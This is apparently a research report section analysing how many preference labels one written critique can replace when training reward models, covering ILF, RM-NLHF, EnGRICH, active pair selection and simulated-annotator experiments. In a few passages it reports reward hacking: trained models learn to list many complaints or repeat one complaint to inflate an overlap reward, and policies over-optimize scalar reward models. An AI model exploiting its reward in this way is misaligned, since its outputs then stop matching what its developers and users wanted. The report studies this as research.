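The Bradley-Terry model allows a rough conversion between win rates against the Reddit users' summaries and win rates against the paid annotators' summaries. The annotators' summaries beat the Reddit users' 72.0% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 0.94 in log-odds. The 51.0% achieved against the Reddit users' summaries in 2022 would therefore be about 29% against the annotators'. The 50.8% achieved against the annotators' summaries in 2023, by combining both kinds of label, would be about 73% against the Reddit users'. These estimates assume that different judges apply the same standards to different posts, but the difference between the two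 baselines is too large to ignore.

The same conversion helps explain the disappointing result with 100 critiques. The 2023 model's win rate of 19.6% would be about 39% against Reddit users' summaries. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the stronger reference summaries account for about two thirds of the fall from 51.0% in 2022. The rest is unexplained, though the 2022 figure has a standard error of 5 points.

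A higher standard doesn't necessarily favour either kind of label if both groups face the same one. It becomes a problem when someone compares a critique result from one paper with a preference result from another, because the papers may have used different standards. A model that reaches 50% with 100 critiques may then be much worse than one that reaches 50% with 5,000 comparisons.

### Human judges, model judges and reward-model accuracy

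Human win rates are the most direct measure of whether people prefer a model's outputs, but they are expensive and noisy. For their 2023 experiment, Scheurer and colleagues measured agreement by having 17 annotators compare summaries of ten posts. Pairs of annotators agreed 70.0% of the time, although ten posts are too few for a precise estimate. Judges can also miss faults that are hard to find without carefully checking the source.

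Language model judges are cheaper, but they may be worst at recognizing the improvements that most require feedback. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* examined pairs of revisions, one made with feedback and one without, in which only the one made with feedback fixed the fault. The judge saw the question and both revisions but not the feedback. For planted errors, it preferred the correct revision 80.9% of the time when Qwen3-8B had written both revisions, but only 54.6% when Gemini 3 Flash had.

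A likely reason is that faults Gemini 3 Flash can't find without help are also hard for another model to detect. To test this, the researchers had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of revisions by Qwen3-8B, only one of which was correct. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time on questions where it could fix the fault with or without feedback, and 72.2% of the time on questions where it had needed the feedback. An experiment with a model judge could therefore underestimate the exchange rate by missing improvements that depended on the critique.

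The evidence from real complaints is weaker. The judge preferred the revision that had apparently fixed the fault only 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B. But another model decided which revisions had fixed the fault, and its agreement with human annotators was low. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors.

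Reward-model accuracy is easy to measure once the comparisons exist. But ILF doesn't produce a reward model, so this metric can't by itself provide an exchange rate between critiques and labels. Annotator error also limits how high the measured accuracy can go. If the 70.0% agreement between annotators results from independent mistakes, each label is right about 82% of the time, and even a perfect reward model would score only about 82%. On that assumption, the 73.4% accuracy in the 2023 experiment is closer to the maximum than it appears.

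Accuracy may also be a poor predictor of output quality after training. In an experiment on how to choose pairs for comparison, for example, the dataset that produced the best fine-tuned model also produced the worst reward model.

### How far training moves the model

ILF changed GPT-3 more than the other fine-tuning methods. Scheurer and colleagues measured this with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if two models assign the same probabilities to every text. The divergence from the original GPT-3 was 1.10 after training on refinements, 0.83 after training on the original summaries, and 0.55 after training on human-written summaries. The researchers had expected refinements to change the model less than human summaries, because GPT-3 assigned higher probabilities to the refinements. They suggest that the larger change may partly explain why ILF did better.

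For best-of-64 sampling, a standard formula gives

log N − (N − 1)/N = log 64 − 63/64 = 3.17.

This figure isn't directly comparable with the others, because it describes how selection changes FeedME's summaries, while the others describe text that the fine-tuned models generated without a prompt. Still, one method may have been much closer to over-optimization than the other. Comparing them at several strengths of training or selection would show whether one type of label was better or whether the developer had pushed one method further.

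### Which comparisons the reward model learns from

The strength of the preference baseline depends on where the comparisons come from. The table gives the accuracy of the reward models trained on the 5,000 new comparisons and on the 90,000 older ones, each tested on both datasets.

| Training data | New data, validation set | New data, development set | Older data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 new comparisons | 73.4 ± 1.9% | 69.5 ± 3.2% | 61.9 ± 0.2% |
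| 90,000 older comparisons | 68.6 ± 2.0% | 69.0 ± 3.2% | 69.3 ± 0.2% |

Each reward model did better on the kind of data it was trained on, despite the large difference in the number of labels. The advantage of the 5,000 new comparisons is less certain than it appears from the headline figures, because it almost disappears on the smaller development set. But even if the two models were equally accurate, one new comparison would be worth about 18 old ones.

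Measuring the exchange rate against the older comparisons would therefore make critiques look more efficient. Critiques of another model's summaries might also transfer badly, but the study didn't test this.

### Choosing which pairs to compare

Developers often choose pairs at random, although some comparisons are much more useful than others. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 openly available models answer each prompt. Several small neural networks estimated the quality of every answer, and the researchers measured uncertainty by how much these estimates varied. The system used the estimates to choose two answers, and a language model judged which was better. After each batch, the researchers updated the estimates and chose the next pairs.

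They then used the resulting preference data to train an 8-billion-parameter model with direct preference optimization and, separately, a reward model. The table shows each model's improvement over its starting score, which was 0.506 for the fine-tuned model (averaged over four benchmarks) and 0.290 for the reward model.

| Method of choosing pairs | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
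| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain outcome (InfoMax) | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Largest plausible quality gap (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Likely best answer against likely worst (DRTS) | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Always Qwen 3 32B over Qwen 3 0.6B (DeltaQwen) | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Fine-tuning on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by DeltaUCB or DRTS produced better models than fine-tuning on 60,000 pairs chosen at random or by several other standard methods. Selection therefore reduced the number of pairs needed by a factor of at least 6 to 12. The reduction was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the results of the full dataset without active selection.

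Selecting which comparisons to label could easily reverse a conclusion about critiques. If one critique is worth five random comparisons, and one selected comparison is worth six random ones, then critiques are five times as efficient per label as random comparisons but only 5/6 as efficient as selected ones.

Most of the improvement in fine-tuning didn't depend on the judge's decisions. DeltaQwen used no judgments, since it always labelled the larger model's answer as better, yet it produced the best fine-tuned model. The trained model seems to have learned mainly from the contrast between a strong model's text and a weak model's. InfoMax, which follows information theory in favouring pairs with an uncertain outcome, did worse than random choice for fine-tuning. The saving in labels is real, but much of it may come from better text rather than from more informative judgments. Human annotators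 might also produce different results from the language model judge.

Selection is less useful when the candidates are more alike. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found little or no benefit over random sampling when models of up to 7 billion parameters learned from comparisons of their own outputs during training. It tested only one selection strategy, which chose prompts by uncertainty and then kept pairs according to the gap in their predicted scores. Outputs from a pool of 30 models vary much more in quality than samples from a single model, which may explain why the two studies' results differ.

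*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger reduction in labels from a different design. Its system updates the reward model and the language model as labels arrive, and uses uncertainty estimates to choose which pairs to label. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched a standard method trained on a fixed set of 200,000. The paper also predicts a 1,000-fold reduction with one million labels, but this is an extrapolation. Because the system changes the training algorithm as well as the choice of pairs, the measured tenfold reduction can't be attributed to selection alone.

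Which pairs are best to compare also depends on the purpose of the comparisons. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) simulated annotators who ranked 100 items with known values. Their method chose comparisons with uncertain outcomes, much as a chess tournament pairs players with similar scores. It needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while random pairs needed more than 17,500 to do better. Such pairs are useful for ranking a fixed set of items, but the simulation did not test whether they help a language model learn to write better text.

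Developers could also select which outputs people critique. Critiques would probably be more useful if annotators spent less time on faults the refiner can already fix. A fair test of selected comparisons would therefore select outputs for critique in a similar way.

### How to check a claimed exchange rate

Before accepting a claim that one critique replaces k comparisons, a reader can check the following:

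1. **The gain without human labels.** The critique group needs a control that trains on refinements written without critiques. The preference group needs one that uses the same outputs with randomly assigned preferences.
2. **The content of the critiques.** Irrelevant critiques and critiques from a cheap model show how much depends on what the annotator wrote.
3. **The models involved.** A stronger refiner can make critiques look better, as can a weak reward model. If a stronger model wrote the preferred outputs, the comparisons include demonstrations.
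4. **Length and computation.** Outputs should be of similar length, and both methods should generate a similar number of them at the time of use.
5. **The standard of success.** Both groups need the same reference outputs and the same judges, who must be able to recognize the faults that the critiques address.
6. **The source of the comparisons.** They should cover outputs like those in the test, and the claim should state whether the developer chose the pairs at random.
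7. **The margin of error.** Between 1,000 and 5,000 comparisons, the accuracy of Scheurer and colleagues' reward model rose by only 6.2 points. On that curve, an error of 2 points in accuracy changes the estimated number of comparisons, and therefore k, by a factor of about 1.7.

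## Critiques as extra supervision for reward models

Some experiments train one model on preference labels alone and another on the same labels plus text that explains them. This removes most other differences between the methods, so the difference in the models' performance shows what the text adds to a comparison. Developers who already have many preference labels may find this measurement more useful than the exchange rate k.

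The added text often explains why one output is better than another, so it isn't always a critique in the strict sense. In some studies, a language model wrote it.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A preference label doesn't include the annotator's reason. If an annotator prefers one summary of a Reddit post because it mentions a first date, a reward model could instead learn to favor the summary's polite ending. It would still predict that label correctly, and the mistake would show up only later, when the model gave high scores to polite summaries that left out important facts.

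Written critiques can reduce this ambiguity in two ways. A reward model can read a critique along with the output, so that it has a description of the relevant fault before it assigns a score. Alternatively, it can write its own critique before giving a verdict. Developers call this kind of model a generative reward model, and they can train it on both the critique and the verdict.

Most generative reward models are trained only on their verdicts. The model judges the same pair several times, earning a reward of 1 when it chooses the output the annotator preferred and 0 otherwise. The GRPO algorithm then makes the judgments with above-average rewards more likely. Because a pair has only two possible verdicts, a model can often be right by chance. If it finds the decisive reason for half of all pairs and guesses on the rest, it chooses correctly 75% of the time, but a third of its correct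 choices are lucky guesses, and training reinforces the faulty reasoning behind them. If the answer were a number from 1 to 100, only about 1% of correct answers would be guesses.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that models often choose the right output for reasons that people didn't give. In 26% of the cases where Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly, its critique didn't match the annotator's. The figure was 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a specialized reward model with 7 billion parameters. These figures may overstate how often the models' reasons were wrong, because a critique can identify a real fault that the annotator didn't mention. The annotators' explanations may also be unreliable, since participants in Wu's study readily justified choices they hadn't made.

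### Explanations as an extra training target

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, added explanations to direct preference optimization. A language model reads two responses and the recorded preference, then writes a rationale, which explains why the preferred response is better. The new loss for each pair is

−log σ(s(preferred) − s(rejected)) − γ log π(rationale | prompt, preference),

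where s is the implicit score from direct preference optimization, π is the model in training and γ sets the weight of the rationale. The first term is the ordinary loss. The second trains the same model to explain the preference. The finished model answers prompts without writing a rationale, so the method costs nothing extra at the time of use.

Just and colleagues report that training with rationales needed as little as a third as much data as ordinary direct preference optimization. With equal amounts of data, rationales improved the win rate against the starting model by 8–9%. They also reduced the tendency towards long answers, especially when they included conciseness as a reason for the preference.

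These rationales contain no information from the annotator beyond the label, because the model that wrote them received nothing from the annotator except the choice of response. By the data-processing inequality, the gain must come from information already in the writing model, or from making the information in the label easier to learn.

Just and colleagues also argue theoretically that rationales reduce the number of examples needed, but the argument relies on restrictive conditions. One condition is that knowing the preference leaves little uncertainty about the rationale. Real rationales vary much more than this. Someone who knows that the first response won still can't predict whether the rationale will mention a missing date or a bug in a program.

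### The claim that one critique is worth 40 comparisons

The largest published estimate of how many preference labels one critique can replace comes from Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*. They had a language model critique each response separately, without telling it which one the annotator preferred. They then appended the critiques to the responses and trained a reward model on 5,000 pairs with human preference labels. The reward model reads the critique before it outputs a score, so the same language model also had to critique every response at test time.

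The table gives the accuracy of a 35-billion-parameter reward model on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with known preferences.

| Critiques | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9% | 69.3% | 60.0% | 71.8% |
| By Command R+ | 30.7% | 71.5% | 61.8% | 81.4% |
| By GPT-4 Turbo | 38.3% | 79.6% | 68.8% | 85.3% |

Critiques improved accuracy in every category, though all three versions did worse than guessing on ordinary chat. Ye and colleagues then trained reward models on up to 200,000 pairs without critiques to see how many it would take to match 5,000 pairs with critiques.

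| Critic | Ordinary pairs needed | Ordinary pairs per pair with critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Command R or LLaMA2-70B-Chat | about 62,000 | 12 |
| Command R+ | about 90,000 | 18 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | more than 200,000 | more than 40 |

Ye and colleagues report the figure of 40 only for the strongest critic and a training set of 5,000 pairs. They describe it in one place as the value of a critique and in another as the value of a pair with critiques. The second description is more accurate because each pair has two critiques.

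The advantage of critiques also shrinks as the training data grow. With critiques by Command R+, it was largest between 5,000 and 50,000 pairs. At around 200,000 pairs, reward models with and without critiques had similar overall accuracy, so the exchange rate for this critic fell from about 18 to about 1. Critiques still helped on difficult chat, where the preferred response often looks worse at first.

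Critiques were less useful when the reward model started from Command R, which had probably already learned from many preference labels. GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised that model's accuracy on difficult chat from 73.9% to 82.5%, but lowered it on reasoning from 90.3% to 87.1%. Poor critiques from the small LLaMA2-7B-Chat reduced a 7-billion-parameter reward model's reasoning accuracy from 54.5% to 43.1%.

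A more basic problem with treating the ratio of 40 as a measure of label efficiency is that the reward model with critiques received GPT-4 Turbo's analysis of every test response, while the reward model trained on 200,000 ordinary pairs received none. The ratio therefore combines the benefit of 10,000 critiques during training with the benefit of GPT-4 Turbo's analysis during the test. Testing a reward model that trained with critiques but scored responses without them would have separated the two effects.

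### Rewarding critiques that match a person's

Recent studies use human explanations from HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which annotators compare two responses and explain their choice. It covers general conversation, code, science and mathematics, and several languages. Wang and colleagues used these explanations to train generative reward models with a method called RM-NLHF:

1. The reward model writes a critique of both responses and chooses one.
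2. GPT-5 mini extracts the main arguments from this critique and from the annotator's explanation, then measures how far they overlap. The measure, F1, falls if the model misses the annotator's arguments or adds others.
3. A wrong choice earns 0 and a right choice earns 1. A right choice also earns a bonus, λ, if the overlap is above 0.5. An answer in the wrong format earns −1.

A model that chooses the second Reddit summary for its polite ending would earn 1, while one that chooses it because the first summary omits the first date would earn 1 + λ. The bonus also makes easy pairs useful. If every attempt chooses correctly, they all get the same reward for the verdict and the model learns nothing from it, but the bonus can still distinguish good critiques from bad ones.

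Human explanations seem to be important for grading the critiques. Wang and colleagues checked 49 machine-written critiques by hand. GPT-5 mini correctly judged whether a critique was sound 86% of the time when it compared the main arguments with a human explanation, but only 49% of the time when it judged the critique directly. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 92% and 73% of the time, respectively. The margins of error are wide with 49 examples, but this is fairly direct evidence that the annotators' explanations contained something the models couldn't fully supply themselves.

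Most preference datasets have no written explanations, so the researchers trained another model, MetaRM, to predict the reward when there is no human text for comparison. They kept updating MetaRM during training because the reward model's critiques changed as it learned.

The full experiment used about 164,000 pairs, of which 36,255 had human explanations. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter reward model chose correctly 63.4% of the time, compared with 61.6% for a version trained on the same pairs but rewarded only for its verdict. The paper gives an average of 64.8% for the first model, which doesn't match the seven scores in the same row, so the gain is about 1.9 points instead of 3.2. The first model scored higher on all seven benchmarks, even though the human explanations came from only one of the training datasets.

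The critiques also became more specific. They used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 in those from the version trained on verdicts. Words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" became more common, while "comprehensive" and "clear" became less common.

Models can also over-optimize a reward for overlap. When the researchers rewarded the model only for finding the annotator's arguments, it learned to list as many complaints as possible. When they rewarded F1 instead, it learned to repeat the same complaint during long training runs, until they prompted GPT-5 mini to check for repetition.

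### From critiques to checklists

A single overlap score discards most of what an annotator wrote. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a large language model, Qwen3.7-Max, to turn each human explanation into a short checklist of specific points that a good critique should make. The researchers use these checklists to train two models. A generator writes checklists from only the prompt and the two responses, and a verifier marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the reward model's critique.

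If m points are matched, u are missing and e are incorrect, the critique's score is

q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e).

A critique that gets two points right, omits one and gets one wrong has a score q of 4/7, or 0.57. The reward for a correct verdict is 1 + 0.5q, so a correct verdict with this critique would receive 1.29. The reward for a wrong verdict is zero, regardless of the critique's score.

The checklist is also used when all eight of the reward model's attempts at a pair choose the wrong response. The model is given one of its failed critiques and the marked checklist, but not the right answer, and tries again. If it chooses correctly, the new judgment replaces the failed one, so the model has a correct judgment to learn from.

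Only 12,000 of the 60,000 training pairs have human explanations. On the rest, the checklist generator learns from the preference labels, with a higher reward for checklists that give better scores to critiques with correct verdicts.

Li and colleagues compared several methods using two starting models. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

| Training method | Pairs used | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
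|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Imitation of human explanations and verdicts | 12,000 | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| Reward for the verdict | 60,000 | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Reward for the verdict and matching reasons (RC-GRPO) | 12,000 | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| RM-NLHF | 60,000 | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 60,000 | 69.2% | 70.3% |

EnGRICH scored about 3 points higher than training on verdicts alone, but RM-NLHF scored almost the same. This casts some doubt on the 1.9-point gain reported in the original RM-NLHF study, although the new test used a third as many explanations and different starting models. Researchers who rerun a competing method may also not get its best performance.

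RC-GRPO used only the 12,000 pairs with explanations, yet it came close to a model trained on the verdicts of all 60,000. One pair with an explanation could be as useful as nearly five pairs without one, but the study didn't train a model on only the verdicts of those 12,000 pairs, which might have done just as well.

Ablations show that most of EnGRICH's gain required extending the checklists beyond the pairs covered by its 12,000 human explanations and improving them with ordinary preference labels. When the researchers stopped updating the checklist generator after it had learned from the explanations, average accuracy fell to 66.2% with Qwen3-4B and 66.7% with Gemma3-12B, about the same as training on verdicts. When they used checklists only for the pairs with human explanations, accuracy was 67.2% and 67.4%, respectively.

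The evidence is clearer that the reward for good critiques worked as intended. With this reward, the share of correct choices whose critiques didn't match the annotator's fell from 34% to 28% for Qwen3-4B and from 26% to 17% for Gemma3-12B. However, this measure is close to what the models were rewarded for during training.

### How few explanations are enough

Wang and colleagues tested whether half of the explanations in HelpSteer3 were enough. They rewarded good critiques on that half and only correct verdicts on the other half. This did worse than ignoring the explanations, which they attribute to the conflicting rewards. When they used MetaRM to predict the missing critique rewards, performance was comparable to training with explanations for every pair. They caution that this may not hold for data unlike HelpSteer3.

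Li and colleagues varied the number of explanations, using 0, 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000 while keeping all 60,000 preference labels. Accuracy and critique quality improved as the number increased, and even a small number of explanations produced gains. A developer might therefore need explanations for only 5% of the pairs.

This test can't isolate the effect of the human explanations. The group without explanations also had no initial training for its checklist generator and verifier, so the other groups gained both the explanations and Qwen3.7-Max's annotations. Having Qwen3.7-Max write checklists without seeing the explanations would show how much the explanations mattered. The test also doesn't show how many extra comparisons would give the same benefit as an explanation, because the researchers didn't measure how much accuracy would improve with more comparisons.

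### The distillation objection

When a strong model writes the critiques, a weaker model may improve just by absorbing the strong model's knowledge, which is called distillation. The gain would then be weak evidence about the value of written feedback from people.

Ye and colleagues tested whether a reward model that read Command R+'s critiques was just copying Command R+'s judgments. They asked Command R+ to rate each response directly from 0 to 10, and argued that a reward model that just copied its judgments couldn't do better than these ratings. On reasoning tasks, the ratings put the preferred response first 6.7% of the time, while the reward model that read the critiques did so 81.4% of the time.

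The baseline is too weak to settle the question. Guessing would be right half the time, and even the reward model without critiques scored 71.8%. Ties probably lowered the baseline's score, because two responses can easily receive the same whole-number rating and only a strictly higher rating counted as correct. Asking Command R+ to choose between the two responses would have been a better test.

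Results with weaker critics are a more convincing reply. Just and colleagues found that rationales helped even when a model with up to 8 billion parameters wrote them, or when the model being trained wrote its own. In the study by Ye and colleagues, each pair with critiques by Command R was worth about 12 ordinary pairs, even though Command R is the same size as the reward model and comes from the same base model. But Command R had received further training, probably including many preference labels, and its critiques could have passed on what it learned from them.

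The objection applies less to RM-NLHF, in which people wrote the explanations and GPT-5 mini only compared them with the model's critiques. EnGRICH falls in between, because Qwen3.7-Max starts from a human explanation but may add its own knowledge when it turns a vague complaint into specific points. The group trained on verdicts had no comparable help.

### More computation per score

A generative reward model has to write a critique before each verdict, and the extra computation adds up during reinforcement learning. Both recent studies ranked groups of responses with a tournament that eliminates a response after two losses. Ranking eight responses this way takes 14 or 15 judgments, each with its own critique, while a standard reward model would need eight short evaluations.

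It isn't clear that small reward models benefit from this extra computation. In tests by Wang and colleagues, three standard reward models with 8 billion parameters averaged between 65.7% and 68.7%, all higher than the 63.4% of the 7-billion-parameter RM-NLHF model. Among larger models, RM-NLHF with 32 billion parameters averaged 73.0%, higher than the 71.8% of a standard model with 70 billion. These models had different training data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

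EnGRICH and the model trained on verdicts alone both write a critique before choosing, and Li and colleagues report similar output lengths and times per judgment, so longer outputs don't explain why EnGRICH did better. EnGRICH does require extra computation during training, when each pair can need four checklists and 32 checks of critiques against them. With RM-NLHF, each training step took 26% longer for the 7-billion-parameter model and 17% longer for the 32-billion-parameter model, and training also required paying for GPT-5 mini.

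The objection applies fully to the study by Ye and colleagues, where only one group needed a language model to critique every response before scoring it. In their own test, asking Command R+ to write a critique before giving its rating raised its reasoning accuracy from 6.7% to 36.9% without any training. Some of the benefit of critiques may therefore come from extra computation during scoring.

### Whether accuracy carried over to trained models

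Ye and colleagues didn't use their reward models to train a language model. The two recent studies did, and both found some improvement.

Wang and colleagues trained two copies of the same 7-billion-parameter language model for 100 steps, one using a reward model trained with RM-NLHF and the other using a reward model trained on verdicts. The first copy had an average win rate of 56% over the second, ranging from 53% to 62% across four language model judges. It also wrote shorter answers, so a bias towards longer ones doesn't explain its lead.

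The difference was larger with best-of-N sampling on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems. Without selection, the language model solved 77.1% of them. It solved 75.0% when the reward model trained on verdicts chose from eight attempts, and 86.0% when the RM-NLHF model chose. The model trained on verdicts did steadily worse as the number of attempts rose from two to eight. This looks like over-optimization, which also affected a reward model trained only on scalar ratings in an experiment with simulated annotators.

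Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter language model with each of their reward models and tested it on three benchmarks.

| Reward model's training | Instruction following | General questions | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model before reinforcement learning | 84.8% | 39.6% | 15.2% |
| Reward for the verdict | 83.7% | 40.5% | 19.2% |
| RM-NLHF | 84.1% | 40.4% | 19.7% |
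| EnGRICH | 87.1% | 42.8% | 21.4% |

As with accuracy, EnGRICH clearly leads, and RM-NLHF differs little from training on verdicts. In creative writing, the reward model trained on preference labels alone achieved about two thirds of EnGRICH's gain. In instruction following, it made the language model slightly worse, while EnGRICH made it better. This result is also the least exposed to the biases of model judges, because a program can check whether the benchmark's instructions were followed.

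## Experiments with simulated annotators

Human critiques are too scarce and expensive for many of the experiments that would settle whether critiques are more sample-efficient than preference labels. A simulated annotator, usually a strong language model, can write 20,000 critiques of a model's newest outputs, or give both a critique and a preference for every prompt. Researchers can also withhold its scores, change the information it receives, and count exactly how many labels each method used. If its preferences follow a known formula, researchers can use that formula to measure the quality of every output without judges.

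### A strong model as the expert

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) used Claude models in place of human experts. Claude Opus 4.1 assessed 1,000-word stories by Qwen3-8B, and Claude Opus 4.5 assessed research plans by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Each plan described the best first experiment for a proposal in AI alignment research. For every output, the Opus model wrote a detailed critique and then gave a score from 0 to 100.

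A second copy of the model in training, called the proxy, acted as the reward model. The researchers trained the story or plan writer against the proxy's scores, collected fresh critiques from the expert, used them to update the proxy, and continued training. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

(score after training − starting score) / (maximum score − starting score).

The maximum came from training directly on the expert's scores, with the expert rating the outputs throughout. This training raised scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans, so recovering 35% of the gap means gaining about 14 points for stories and 6 for plans.

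The first way of updating the proxy was to give it a rubric:

1. The expert model read ten outputs, its own assessments of them, and the proxy's assessments.
2. It wrote a rubric to help the proxy match its scores. The researchers generated 20 rubrics for stories or ten for plans.
3. They kept the three rubrics that agreed best with the expert on a separate set of outputs.
4. They trained the writer for 50 steps at a time and checked whether the expert's scores were still rising. If the scores fell significantly, they collected new assessments and wrote new rubrics.

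The second method was to fine-tune the proxy to reproduce the expert's full assessments, including the scores. The table shows the share of the gap recovered and the reduction in expert samples needed compared with training directly on the expert's scores.

| Method | Stories, Qwen3-8B | Research plans, Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy with the expert's instructions only | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics | up to 35%, 50 times fewer | about 35%, 30 times fewer |
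| Fine-tuning on full assessments | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning with more assessments | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

Rubrics helped with stories but not with plans, which Haiku 4.5 graded about as well without a rubric. Even for stories, little of the saving depended on having many critiques. The whole run used about 3,000 expert samples, and most of them went to selecting rubrics and checking for over-optimization. Both tasks require only the expert's scores.

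Fine-tuning worked much better but needed thousands of critiques. When Ye and Benton fine-tuned the story proxy on a small number of assessments, it agreed with the expert less than it had before fine-tuning, so they started with at least 3,000, whereas the early demonstrations trained models on 100.

Fresh critiques also seemed to help. The researchers retrained the story writer from the beginning with proxies from different stages of the process. It recovered the full gap with proxies trained on critiques of later outputs, but not with the first proxy, which was trained only on critiques of the untrained model's stories. The later proxies had also been trained on more critiques, so this test doesn't separate the effect of freshness from that of quantity. In the 2023 summarization experiment, fresh critiques brought no measurable benefit.

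### Critiques without scores, and scores without critiques

In a further experiment on stories, Ye and Benton showed the proxy the expert's critique of a story but not the score, and the proxy used the critique to write its own assessment. They discarded any assessments that mentioned the critique, then trained the proxy to produce the rest without seeing the critique. This recovered about 80% of the gap, the same as when the proxy also saw the expert's score. People who write critiques may therefore not need to rate the outputs as well.

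In the other experiment, the researchers discarded the critiques and trained a reward model to predict the expert's scores. They gave it 20,000 samples at the start and 10,000 more at each update, compared with 3,000 and 1,500 for the proxy that learned from critiques alone. Reinforcement learning still over-optimized it within 200 steps of every update. After each update, its scores agreed with the expert's again, but the agreement soon collapsed as the stories changed.

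This is good evidence that training on detailed assessments can produce a more robust reward model than training on scalar ratings. But the model trained on ratings output a number immediately, while the other wrote an assessment first and so used more computation for each story. Some of its robustness may have come from that extra reasoning. A fairer control would also write an assessment before scoring, but be trained only on whether its final score matched the expert's, as in the studies of generative reward models.

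Neither comparison shows how many preference labels a critique can replace, because no group learned from pairwise comparisons. The reported savings are relative to direct training on scalar ratings, which needed roughly 150,000 expert samples for stories, 50 times the 3,000 used with rubrics. Direct training uses the expert in place of a reward model, so every new output needs a new rating. A reward model trained on pairwise comparisons can also score outputs that nobody has labelled, so it might have saved many expert samples too. The factor of 20 therefore reflects both the benefit of having a reward model and the benefit of training it on text.

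The size of the effects is also somewhat uncertain, because the researchers ran each method with only one or two random seeds and found significant variation between runs on identical data. They consider this variation small compared with the differences between methods. That is plausible for 8% against 80%, but a smaller difference, such as 35% against 39%, could easily be due to chance.

### One message against 8 to 16 comparisons

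Kobalczyk and colleagues compare their system with one that learns from pairwise labels. Their system extends Bayesian optimization, a method for tuning systems that take a lot of time or money to test. The method fits a statistical model to the results so far, predicts how good untested settings would be, and uses the model's uncertainty to choose what to try next. In their version, the system learns what counts as good from a decision maker's comments.

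The main experiments covered ten tasks, including designing safer cars, setting the temperature of a room, and choosing a neural network. Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available language model, played the decision maker. It received a description of the formula that defined its preferences and a table with the exact score of every result so far, and was instructed to answer the system's questions in natural language without revealing the formula. The comparison group received error-free pairwise labels calculated from the same scores, for informative pairs selected by an algorithm.

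Averaged over the ten tasks, the system with one message per round matched or beat preference-based optimization with 8 to 16 comparisons per round. It did similarly well against optimization with the exact scores of up to 16 results per round. Its advantage was greatest in the first few rounds. Over 16 rounds, the methods that used comparisons or exact scores caught up and sometimes overtook it. As with the critiques for reward models, each message replaced fewer labels as the number of labels grew.

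The count of one message per round also omits the opening message, written by the researchers, in which the simulated decision maker stated its goal before the system had produced any results. Some of these messages were very informative. In one task, preferences depended on how close four measurements were to an ideal set of values, and the opening message gave those values.

The table shows the best score found (the maximum is 1) in three tasks that share the same underlying system, with two messages or two comparisons per round. Both groups started from the same score in each task.

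| Content of the opening message | Round 2: messages | Round 2: comparisons | Round 8: messages | Round 8: comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ideal value of every measurement | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| The threshold for every measurement | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| A general wish for every measurement to be high | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

Language had a larger advantage in the tasks where the opening message revealed more. The three tasks also differ in other ways, so they can't establish that the message was the cause. The opening message was an instruction given before any output existed, not a critique, and the comparison group received nothing equivalent. None of the published ablations removed it. A real engineer may well be able to state a target in advance, which is a good reason to ask for one, but the rate of 8 to 16 measures the value of instructions and critiques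 together.

The later messages were also answers to targeted questions. The system could ask the decision maker to rank several results, rate one, or explain a choice between two, so a single answer could contain both a comparison and the reason for it.

The temperature task is closer to ordinary conversation, because the simulated office worker began by saying only that conditions should suit its preferences. When asked for details, it requested a floor temperature of 22 to 24°C. Later it said that 20 to 22°C would be perfect, and later still 20 to 24°C. The formula treated anything from 19 to 26°C as ideal. The messages were somewhat inconsistent, as a person's might be, but every range they gave fell within the ideal one.

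The same Llama model simulated the decision maker and interpreted its messages, so its interpretations might have been unusually accurate because the phrasing was its own. Kobalczyk and colleagues tested this indirectly by using Qwen3-14B and another Llama model as interpreters on the three tasks in the table, and the results were similar. Models with 8 billion parameters couldn't reliably produce answers in the format the system required.

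### A smaller advantage on summaries

In the experiment closest to this report's subject, the researchers applied the system to news summaries. The system adjusted four settings of a language model, such as its maximum output length. In each round, it tried four combinations of settings on three articles, and the simulated decision maker commented on the four summaries of each article. The system performed about as well as preference-based optimization with six comparisons per round, which is every possible pairing of four combinations.

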